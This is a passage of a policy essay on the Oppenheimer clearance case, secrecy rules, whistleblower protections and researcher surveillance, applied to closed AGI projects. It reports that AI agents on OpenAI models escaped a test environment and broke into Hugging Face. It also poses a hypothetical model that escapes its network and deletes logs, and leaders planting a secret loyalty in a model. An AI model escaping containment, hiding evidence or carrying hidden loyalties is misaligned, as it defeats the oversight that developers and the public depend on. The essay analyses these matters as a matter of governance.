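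Strauss also knew what the defense was planning, because the FBI tapped the telephones of Oppenheimer and his lawyers. According to a history by Priscilla McMillan, quoted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, one FBI official carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. Strauss, who would vote on the outcome, used them to suggest questions for witnesses.

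Forty witnesses testified. John Lansdale, an Army security officer whom Oppenheimer had misled in 1943, called him loyal and discreet. Groves said he would not clear Oppenheimer under the rules of 1954. Teller considered Oppenheimer loyal but wanted to see the country's interests in hands "which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Vannevar Bush, who had helped lead American wartime research, objected that no board should judge a man for strong opinions, and told the members that if they wanted to try that case, they could try him.

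### Two decisions on different grounds

On May 27 all three members of the board found that Oppenheimer was a loyal citizen who kept secrets well, but two of them, Gray and Morgan, recommended against restoring his clearance. Papers Past's *Dr. Oppenheimer Suspended*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that June, lists their four grounds: he had shown serious disregard for the security system, he was susceptible to influence, his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program was disturbing, and he had been less than candid with the board.

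The third ground caused most of the trouble. The board found that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer had neither openly opposed the bomb nor refused to cooperate. Yet it also said the work would have proceeded "with considerably more vigor" if he had supported it enthusiastically, according to Time's *The Atom*. Gray and Morgan doubted whether he should take part in future programs if he showed "the same attitudes". In other words, they held a loyal adviser's lack of enthusiasm against him. Evans dissented, writing that Oppenheimer was less of a risk than in 1947, when the AEC had cleared him, and that denying him clearance now would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country".

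Gray and Morgan seem to have been uneasy about the result themselves. According to Time, they wrote that good sense would have allowed the government simply not to use Oppenheimer as a consultant, but that the regulations required a yes or a no.

Nichols (1954) informed Oppenheimer that he could ask a review board to look at the case, but Oppenheimer went straight to the commissioners. They refused to hear his lawyers in person but accepted a written brief. Commissioner Joseph Campbell wrote in the published opinions of the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) that even this departed from the procedures. Five days after the brief arrived, Nichols sent the commissioners a recommendation based on different reasoning from the hearing board's. He set aside Oppenheimer's opinions about the bomb and argued that Oppenheimer was a liar, whose story to Pash was probably true and whose later account was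 false. Oppenheimer's lawyers first read the recommendation after the case was over, so they could not answer it.

On June 29 the commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer, about 32 hours before his consulting contract and clearance were due to expire. Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell signed the main opinion, in which the Atomic Energy Commission found "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and associations with communists that went well beyond what was prudent. The Commission also said that neither the commissioners nor Gray's board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. That is hard to reconcile with the board's third ground, even if the board was objecting to his conduct rather than his opinions, because the conduct it described was mostly a lack of enthusiasm.

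The opinion gave six examples of falsehood. Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the commission, answered them in a dissent.

| The majority's example | Smyth's answer |
|---|---|
| In 1943 Oppenheimer told Pash a false story about the Chevalier approach. | The lie was inexcusable, but he corrected it in 1946 and did nothing like it again. |
| He testified that he would not have supported the return of Rossi Lomanitz, a former student, to the project if he had known Lomanitz was a communist or had talked about the work. In 1943 he had told officers that he knew both. | This was an error of memory. His 1943 letter of support went to an officer who already knew the facts, and it said he could not endorse the request absolutely. |
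| In 1943 he implied that he did not know Rudy Lambert, a party official. In 1954 he admitted having met him at least six times. | The charge depends on a garbled transcript. |
| In 1949 he wrote to a newspaper in terms that contradicted his testimony to Congress about the physicist Bernard Peters. | The letter defended the principle that political views should not cost a scientist a teaching job. |
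| He called his committee "surprisingly unanimous" on the hydrogen bomb, although an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to him with a different view. | He had no reason to suppress a letter and then leave it in files he handed to the AEC. Seaborg raised no objection at the next meeting. |
| In 1950 he told the FBI that he had learned only from public reports that the physicist Joseph Weinberg was a communist. He had told an officer so in 1943. | This charge also depends on the garbled transcript. |

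The first example is by far the strongest, and Oppenheimer admitted it. In the second and sixth, he seems more likely to have forgotten a conversation than to have hidden it, because the security officers had his earlier statement on record. The fifth brought the hydrogen bomb back into a decision that was supposed to have nothing to do with it.

The commissioners disagreed about whether Oppenheimer was disloyal. Zuckert considered him a security risk because of the combination of incidents, none of which would have been decisive alone, but did not think the evidence justified calling him disloyal. Thomas Murray did call him disloyal. In a concurring opinion, Murray (1954) wrote that loyalty, for a person inside the security system, means obedience to security regulations, and that Oppenheimer had disobeyed them. Gray's board had unanimously found Oppenheimer loyal, and it also believed he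 could keep a secret. Murray's definition let him reach the opposite conclusion about loyalty without disputing the board's view on secrecy.

### How strong the case for revocation was

The best argument for revoking Oppenheimer's clearance rests on how he handled an approach from his friend Haakon Chevalier, not on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer directed the country's most secret laboratory. Chevalier brought him what looked like an offer from Soviet intelligence, and Oppenheimer didn't report it for months. When he did, he told investigators about approaches that he later said had never happened, and he withheld Chevalier's name for almost four more months. He admitted under oath that this had impeded the investigation. He stayed friends with Chevalier and dined with him in Paris in December 1953.

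A project depends on its staff to report attempts to recruit them, because it may never hear of those attempts otherwise. If it excuses a false report from a famous scientist, it will find it hard to punish a junior one for the same thing. *Varied Press Reaction To Oppenheimer Case*, on Papers Past, reports that the New York Herald Tribune made a similar point when it argued that Oppenheimer had to stand on an equal footing with people of less genius. Eisenhower's order also resolved doubt against the individual, and Oppenheimer's admitted lie to counterintelligence officers was stronger grounds for denying clearance than doubt alone.

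In his dissent, Smyth (1954) held that the only question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, intentionally or not, and that character and associations mattered only as evidence about that. The government had watched Oppenheimer for 11 years, opened his mail and tapped his telephone, and it had no sign that he had ever given away a secret. That record is far better evidence than an adjudicator usually has. Most of the facts against him were also old. Groves had known about his communist ties in 1943, and the AEC had known about Chevalier when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947.

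If the commissioners had let Oppenheimer's contract lapse, they would probably have faced the question of his clearance again within a year. Zuckert pointed out that other agencies relied on the AEC's clearance when they consulted Oppenheimer, and that Los Alamos was still sending him detailed reports on weapons. One government committee had just written that it would need his advice in the coming months. These facts weaken the argument, often made by critics, that the decision was pointless because his access was about to expire.

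Oppenheimer's 1943 lie would have been a good reason to refuse him a clearance at the time, but it was a much weaker reason to revoke his clearance in 1954. By then, officials who knew about the lie had trusted him for a decade without demonstrable harm. The rules had become stricter, which explains part of the change. But Oppenheimer had also lost an argument about weapons policy, and Lewis Strauss, whom he had humiliated, now ran the AEC.

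### What later research changed

Later research has contradicted Borden's charge that Oppenheimer was a spy. In 2009, John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev concluded from Vassiliev's notes on Soviet intelligence archives that Soviet officers had repeatedly tried and failed to recruit Oppenheimer. A few writers still think he made espionage easier for others, mainly because of one disputed Soviet letter.

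The claim that Oppenheimer held up the hydrogen bomb also looks weak, because the design he opposed in 1949 did not work. The Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* made the whole record public for the first time, 60 years after the AEC released a censored version. Scholars judged that the newly released testimony "tends to exonerate him", according to a New York Times report quoted in East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

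Oppenheimer always denied having been a member of the Communist Party. The historian Gregg Herken concluded in 2002 that he had belonged to a secret party group at Berkeley, although Herken did not think he was a spy. Other biographers dispute his membership. If Herken is right, Oppenheimer lied about it to the board in 1954, and the majority had a stronger case for doubting his honesty than it knew.

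On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the AEC's 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said the AEC had used "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". In her order, she found these failures material to the fairness of the proceeding. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance, which she thought nobody could properly decide 70 years later, and she did not restore it. The historian Barton Bernstein criticized the order for not addressing the evidence that Oppenheimer had belonged to the Communist Party. But his objection concerns whether Oppenheimer should have been cleared, and an unfair procedure is a good reason to annul a decision even if a fair one might have led to the same result.

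### How weighing attitudes punishes dissent

The commissioners who voted against Oppenheimer mostly denied that they were punishing his opinions, and some of them probably meant it. A clearance system can still punish dissent, because someone has to decide whose file to reopen and may choose a dissenter's. Smyth remarked that few people could be investigated for 15 years without others misreading some of their actions.

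Suppose that in any year a closed project's employee has a 5% chance of doing something that would look bad in a security file, such as forgetting to report a contact. After 15 years, 54% of the staff have at least one such entry:

$$1-(1-0.05)^{15}\approx 0.54$$

Now suppose that 200 of the project's 2,000 staff openly oppose its plans. Annoyed managers ask for a review of all 200 files, while only one in 20 of the other 1,800 employees is reviewed. Reviewers find a bad entry for about 107 dissenters and about 48 other employees. A dissenter is then 20 times as likely as a colleague to have a bad entry found, although the two groups behave identically. All 155 entries are real, so an adjudicator who looks at each case separately will see nothing wrong with the reviews. The figures are invented, but the mechanism resembles what happened to Oppenheimer, whose file had existed for years before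 his enemies had a reason to use it.

Examining attitudes has some value, since Fuchs and Hall both gave secrets away because of their beliefs, and an official who had understood those beliefs might have stopped them. But as with the polygraph, most of the people flagged would be loyal. If two of the 2,000 staff are spies, and spies are three times as likely as loyal colleagues to oppose the project's plans openly, then removing all the dissenters would on average remove about 330 loyal people for each spy. Even a factor of three is a generous estimate, because a trained spy has good reason to keep quiet and seem enthusiastic, as Koval did, so open disagreement may be a slight sign of innocence.

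An opinion also reveals little about allegiance if loyal people of every kind share it. *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), an essay by a writer who had read the whole transcript, observed that people with very different politics had supported each of Oppenheimer's reasons for opposing the crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Seven other members of his committee had voted as he did, and the government put none of them through a hearing for it.

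Advisers who see a colleague lose his clearance this way have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. Garrison asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a later board might weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program". The Council of the American Physical Society, in a statement printed by the American Institute of Physics, declined to judge whether Oppenheimer met the AEC's requirements but objected to the use of his advice against him. In another protest, scientists described the security system as driven more by "the risks of politics" than by the risk of disclosure (The Press, *Protest by U.S. Scientists*, 1954). At Los Alamos, 494 scientists signed a petition against the board's decision. They accepted that the government could choose its advisers but called it inexcusable to use the security system to get rid of a loyal adviser it no longer wanted.

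The petition points to a fairly simple safeguard. A project needs to be able to take someone off a piece of work, or stop asking for their advice, without calling them a security risk. If managers have an honest way to do this, they are less tempted to search the person's file for a reason. The security office would then have to name an act or circumstance that makes a leak more likely, and show that it treats people who agree with the leadership the same way. Oppenheimer's lie to Pash would meet the first condition, but his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb would not.

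### Loyalty to whom

Suppose a researcher at a closed AGI project thinks it should slow down. She believes nobody can yet tell whether the next model will be safe, and she says so in meetings. She asks to transfer off the team trying to automate AI research. She has never told an outsider anything. Whether she is loyal depends on what she is supposed to be loyal to.

If the answer is the state, Murray's opinion offers a surprisingly liberal test, considering how he voted. He wrote that the government can command a citizen's service but not their enthusiasm, and may punish disobedience but not "dissent in thought and utterance". He thought a scientist with moral doubts has a right to voice them. The researcher passes this test as long as she follows the security rules. She might well fail Gray and Morgan's test, since they worried that Oppenheimer's influence had not always served the country's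 "strongest offensive military interests".

Murray's test has its own problem because it makes loyalty depend on whatever the rules happen to be. He would have disqualified Oppenheimer for seeing the wrong friends even if the meetings were innocent. A project using this test could write rules so broad that nearly everyone breaks one, such as a duty to report every conversation with a foreign colleague, and then choose whom to call disloyal.

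Loyalty to a company is narrower than loyalty to the state. An employee owes an employer honest work and confidentiality, but hardly a belief that the employer should win. In a project that the state protects and a company runs, the two loyalties could conflict. If the government ordered a slowdown and the company's executives wanted to evade it, a researcher who opposed racing would be loyal to the state but, in the executives' eyes, disloyal to the company.

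AI companies often ask for loyalty to a mission. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that the company's primary duty is to humanity, and that it will stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The researcher could quote that charter in her own defense, but so could everyone else. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Their letter said the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Both sides claimed to serve the mission, so a test of loyalty to it would have tested whose interpretation a person accepted.

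This is more dangerous in a closed project whose leaders want to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Such leaders would most like to remove the people who refuse to help. They can use a loyalty test to do this in a way that looks respectable, and the staff who remain will have learned to agree with them.

Loyalty to the public, or to humanity, is the most attractive of these ideas and the hardest for a security officer to accept. Hall could have claimed it when he gave Moscow the implosion design, since he said he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British group, had joined because of Germany's bomb project, and he resigned after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given it up. Security officers had a file that accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but he showed that much of it was false. The Army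 let him leave on condition that he not tell his colleagues why.

An official who compared only their attitudes in 1944 would have had trouble telling Hall from Rotblat, since both had come to distrust the project's purpose. They differed in what they did with its secrets. A fair project would therefore ask only that the researcher who wants to slow down keep its secrets, truthfully report any attempt to recruit her, and not sabotage work she dislikes. It can ask this without examining her beliefs. If she discovers a danger that the project's leaders are hiding, however, she cannot both keep the secret and protect the public unless the rules let her report it to someone.

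## Speech limits: secrecy agreements, review before publication and whistleblowing

Suppose the researcher who wants her project to slow down learns that the newest model got out of its isolated network during a safety test and deleted the logs, but that the project reported to the government that the model had passed. She works on training and heard about the test from a colleague on the safety team. Whom she may tell depends mostly on what she has signed and on whether the government has classified the result.

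### What a signature can forbid

AI companies already require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and can fire or sue those who break them. The agreements bind only the people who sign them, but trade secret law also lets a company sue an outsider who knowingly acquires a stolen secret. Because the First Amendment restrains the government but not private employers, a closed project run by a company could forbid some speech that a state laboratory could not.

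Some of these agreements have covered criticism as well as secrets. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). A hotline would help the researcher only if the people who hid the test result did not control it.

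Government secrecy agreements last for life. Anyone who receives classified information signs one, usually Standard Form 312, and leaking the information can also be a crime. Intelligence agencies also require current and former staff to submit their writing for review before publication.

Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst who served in Saigon, had signed an agreement of this kind. In 1977 he published a book criticizing the American evacuation of the city, without first submitting it to the agency. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, six to three, in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), without hearing oral argument. It gave the government all his earnings from the book. The majority reasoned that an agency cannot protect its secrets if each former employee decides alone what is harmless.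 In a footnote, it added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on Snepp even without an express agreement.

Appeals courts have ruled that reviewers may remove only classified material. But the reviewers work for the institution that the author may be criticizing. In 2020 a career official spent about four months reviewing a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. The White House withheld approval and assigned a second review to a political appointee, who disagreed. Even an honest four-month review could delay an AI researcher's warning about a model until after the project had replaced it.

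### Secrets that bind people who signed nothing

The Restricted Data rules on nuclear weapons information apply even to people who have not signed a secrecy agreement. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no clearance and had pieced the design together from interviews and unclassified material. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in *United States v. Progressive* a federal judge temporarily barred publication. Six months later a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article. No appeals court ever ruled on whether Congress can make a private person's own idea secret from the moment they have it.

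| Tool | Whom it binds | Use in AI research today |
|---|---|---|
| Company confidentiality agreement | People who sign it | Yes, and companies use it widely |
| Government secrecy agreement | People who sign it to receive classified information | Yes, but only for classified information |
| Prepublication review | Mainly staff who agree to it as a condition of access | Yes, if the government makes it a condition of joining a classified project |
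| Restricted Data | Everyone | Only if the work reveals nuclear weapons information |

The government cannot classify a private company's training methods at will, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A contract can bring a company's work under government control. If the government gave a company's engineers clearances so that it could warn them about foreign spies, the engineers would have to keep the warnings secret, but their own research would remain an ordinary trade secret.

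Congress would have to pass a new law to extend the rule in *Progressive* to AI, and that law would face a constitutional challenge. It would also be hard to apply because researchers at universities and companies in many countries study AI, whereas in 1946 the American government controlled nearly all the country's work on nuclear weapons. An American graduate student could break the law by describing an idea that a researcher in China was free to publish. A law that bound only the project's staff would be easier to defend, but the agreements they sign already impose most of the same restrictions.

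### The petition that Truman never saw

In July 1945 Leo Szilard, then at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the version dated July 17.

Because the bomb was secret, Szilard was allowed to send the petition to the president only through the project's chain of command. He gave it to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, in an envelope addressed to Truman. On July 24 Compton sent it to Colonel Nichols, who passed it to General Groves the next day. Groves held it until August 1, when a messenger took it to Secretary of War Henry Stimson's office. Officials there decided not to forward it because they considered the matter settled and the president was abroad. The United States bombed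 Hiroshima on August 6, and Truman almost certainly never saw the petition.

Szilard then asked for permission to publish the petition. Truman had already announced the bomb, and the petition did not explain how to build one. The Army classified it as secret anyway, and it stayed secret for more than a decade.

The petition would probably not have changed Truman's mind. An earlier report from the Chicago scientists, which made similar arguments, had reached Stimson's office in June, and the order to use the bomb went out on July 25. But Truman should have been the one to decide whether the petition contained anything new to him. Everyone who delayed it was cleared to read it, so the delay was not needed to protect the secret. Secrecy had left the scientists no other way to reach Truman, which let Groves decide when a protest against his own project would arrive.

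### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 AI researchers could appeal to the government openly, which Szilard could not do. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The letter followed an incident that month in which AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

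A closed project would have some reason to forbid a letter like this. The signatures would give a foreign intelligence service a list of discontented staff. If the project's existence were classified, as the Manhattan Project's was, nobody could sign as an employee without revealing a secret. Otherwise the letter would be hard to suppress through prepublication review, because it contains no training methods and reviewers may remove only classified material. A private company under state protection could still forbid it under company policy.

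The project could reduce the danger to its staff by publishing the number of signatories and giving the names only to cleared officials. A complete ban on signing would keep lawmakers from learning what the people building the technology think of it, and lawmakers do respond to such views. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that members of Congress called for new AI rules in September after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned that the technology could escape human control.

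### The dismissals at OpenAI

By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety employees: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had let METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

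OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each researcher had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

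The three gave their own accounts in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he told his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and never gave away the company's intellectual property.
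- Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says its IT staff failed to remove that access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source for a September 1 article about OpenAI's Astra model in *The Information*, a technology news site. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumor that one of them shared a memo written for the board. They say OpenAI never raised the rumor with them, so they could not respond to it.

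OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. METR declined to comment on the firings, so outsiders cannot tell whether Korbak gave METR anything it should not have had. A September letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. With limits that tight, a contact who tried hard to help the investigators could easily break a rule. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while he was working on it.

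The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can act in good faith and still break a rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more readily against people who annoy it. Wang's case is about an inbox, so it fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI was punishing contact with METR. But whichever account is right, the firings can frighten the remaining staff, because nobody has told them exactly what to avoid. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

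This problem would be worse in a closed project, which could classify the reasons for a dismissal. Neither the dismissed researcher nor the outside evaluator could then lawfully discuss those reasons in public.

### California's SB 53

The researcher with the hidden test result might first turn to California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. Under this law, developers may not prevent certain employees from reporting dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. The law also protects reports to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

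But the law's whistleblower provisions cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so she probably doesn't qualify, though her colleague on the safety team probably does. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

SB 53 also protects warnings about danger only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, a limit that Sayidali and colleagues criticize. One escape inside a test network might not seem to meet that threshold. But the act also protects employees who report that a developer has violated it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The colleague would therefore do better to report that the project lied about the test than to try to prove how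 many people the model could kill.

The attorney general could use such a report in a lawsuit like the one California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may not have been hiding the rest, since it had spent recent months reviewing its agents' past activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. An employee who had reported those signs could have made a difference.

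SB 53 would be much less useful to whistleblowers in a closed project. A state has little power to regulate a federal laboratory, and a cleared employee who gave a classified test result to California's attorney general could be committing a federal crime. Congress might also remove the law's protection for employees of private companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September draft in the Senate would override state AI laws.

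### The federal AI whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. Congress's official record, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), shows that the bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page of the same name still listed it there in July 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the whistleblower bill's best chance of reaching a vote. If no version becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

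The bill would protect the researcher better than SB 53 does. It would cover AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. She would not need to work on safety or show that the danger is catastrophic. A model that escapes and deletes the evidence would plausibly count as such a danger, especially if its developers plan to give it more access.

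The bill still has gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a July analysis, that it could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. The defense amendment extends protection to contractors, which should help the evaluators. Protection from dismissal also doesn't give anyone permission to disclose a classified fact. If the test result were classified, the researcher would still need a recipient with the right clearance.

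### Complaints about classified work

Federal law already provides a route for complaints about classified intelligence work. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who works inside an agency to investigate it but is meant to be independent of its leadership. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible and then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can still contact the committees after notifying the agency and following its instructions for protecting the information.

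The researcher could use this route to hand over the whole result, including the logs and training details. But she would have to show that the matter concerns an intelligence activity, and a Department of Energy project might not count as one. The law also excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A report that the project had falsified a test would qualify, but a plea to slow down or Szilard's petition would not.

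Other laws protect some government employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, but they exempt intelligence work. Any law creating a closed project should therefore specify which inspector general covers the project and which congressional committees its staff may speak to.

Even a clear route can fail if an official refuses to pass a complaint on. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it within seven days, because the Justice Department had advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received the complaint only after the dispute became public. A complaint about an AI project could be blocked in the same way, and the public might never learn of it.

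### When a warning gives away the method

The argument for tight limits on speech is strongest when a warning would reveal a secret. Suppose the model escaped because engineers had found a new way to train it to keep working on a problem for weeks. To show that the danger is real, the researcher would have to describe the training, and a rival would then learn that the method works and roughly how to copy it. The September article about Astra raised a similar difficulty, because a reader who learns that a company's new design is harder to monitor also learns that the design exists. Korbak and colleagues share the concern about monitoring but say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

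A public warning also cannot be taken back, and one person can give it alone. If each of 2,000 staff independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly deciding that the public needed to know a secret, the chance that at least one would publish it would be about 86%. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Even a project with thoughtful, loyal staff therefore has a reason not to let each of them make the decision alone.

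Both points are good reasons to keep methods out of the newspapers, but not to keep them from cleared outsiders. The researcher could give the full evidence to a small group of people who hold clearances but do not work for the project, such as technical staff of a congressional committee or government-approved evaluators. They could check whether she was right before anyone published anything, which would also catch an alarmed employee's mistakes. Publishing their findings need not reveal the method. For example, the sentence "the model escaped its test network, and the project told the government that it had not" would not reveal how to train such a model.

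Like reviewers who see across compartments, the people who receive complaints would need jobs that do not depend on the project's leaders and direct access to its records. They would also need a deadline for passing a serious complaint to someone with authority to stop the project, because Stimson's officials were fully cleared and still kept Szilard's petition instead of passing it on.

The recipients might still do nothing, or be part of the concealment. In that case, Congress could protect an employee who, after the deadline, publishes the conclusion without the method. Security officers would dislike this exception because people will disagree about which details reveal a method. But some employees will go to a journalist anyway if every official route fails, and the journalist may print the method along with the warning.

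## Travel limits and surveillance of researchers

A secrecy agreement cannot prevent a forbidden conversation, so a project may add travel limits and surveillance. Travel limits keep researchers away from places where a rival could easily approach them, and surveillance lets the project find out whom they talked to anyway. The Manhattan Project used both heavily.

### Post Office Box 1663

Everyone who lived at Los Alamos during the war had the same postal address, P.O. Box 1663, Santa Fe, which even appeared on the birth certificates of babies born there. In December 1943 Groves and Oppenheimer introduced mail censorship. According to the Nuclear Museum, staff and their families had to leave outgoing letters unsealed for censors to read, and censors also read incoming mail before delivery. Letters could not describe the work or say how many people were on the project. Oppenheimer did not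 let censors cut passages out of incoming letters, a practice they used on soldiers' mail.

Staff at Los Alamos could go to Santa Fe with a pass. For more than a year, until the Army relaxed the rule in late 1944, they could travel beyond the surrounding area only on project business or in an emergency. Groves assigned bodyguards to Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and a few other leading scientists, and he told Oppenheimer not to fly or to drive any distance alone. At least some of the guards also reported on the men they protected.

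The Army had assigned its first two counterintelligence agents to the Manhattan Project by February 1943, according to *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016). Later agents took ordinary jobs at the sites as cover and recruited workers as informants. At Oak Ridge, informants mailed reports on their colleagues to a made-up insurance company in Knoxville.

The controls at Los Alamos had gaps. Feynman said he found a hole in the fence and repeatedly walked out through the gate and came back through the hole until the guard noticed that he never seemed to come in. Spies exploited more serious gaps. Fuchs drove to Santa Fe, which the rules allowed, and handed his papers to Harry Gold. Hall and his college friend reportedly arranged a meeting by mail, using Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* as a code for the date.

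### The surveillance of Leo Szilard

Groves distrusted Leo Szilard, who openly opposed compartmentalization and thought scientists should run the project. In October 1942 Arthur Compton tried to move Szilard out of the Chicago laboratory and worried that he might leave. Groves responded by drafting a letter to the Attorney General in the name of the Secretary of War. The draft, which *The plot against Leo Szilard* (2015) reproduces, called Szilard an "enemy alien" and asked the government to intern him for the rest of the war. Compton and Szilard reached an agreement, and OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, credits a hasty telegram from Compton with stopping the letter.

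Groves had agents follow Szilard, who became an American citizen in March 1943. In June they reported that he bought food in delicatessens, went to a barber for a shave, and sometimes walked out of a door, turned around and came back. Security officials recommended that month that the Army stop watching him. Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", because one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information.

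Groves was right that a spy needs very little contact, but this is also a reason to doubt that following people works. Suppose that a project has its agents follow each of 2,000 employees on one day in 20, and that a spy meets a foreign contact four times a year. The chance that agents see at least one of those meetings in a year is

$$1-(1-0.05)^4\approx 0.19$$

If following one person around the clock takes 20 agents, the project needs 2,000 agents, as many as it has employees, to get that 19% chance. Even then, the agents might see only two people having lunch. Another flaw in Groves's reasoning is that the person under surveillance can never clear his name if years without a suspicious act count for nothing.

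On July 4, 1945, Groves was still looking for evidence against Szilard. He wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, about a meeting between Cherwell and Szilard in 1943. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, he complained that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly with security. By then Szilard was trying to persuade politicians not to use the bomb on Japan, and the first draft of his petition is dated the day before Groves's letter. Groves may not have seen the draft yet, but he had a strong interest in discrediting Szilard. No evidence emerged that Szilard had passed secrets to anyone.

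Agents also watched the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and his son, whom they knew as the Bakers. A February 1944 report in the Nuclear Museum's *Bohr's Safety* is mostly about how absent-minded both men were. Bohr needed protection because he had recently escaped from German-occupied Denmark.

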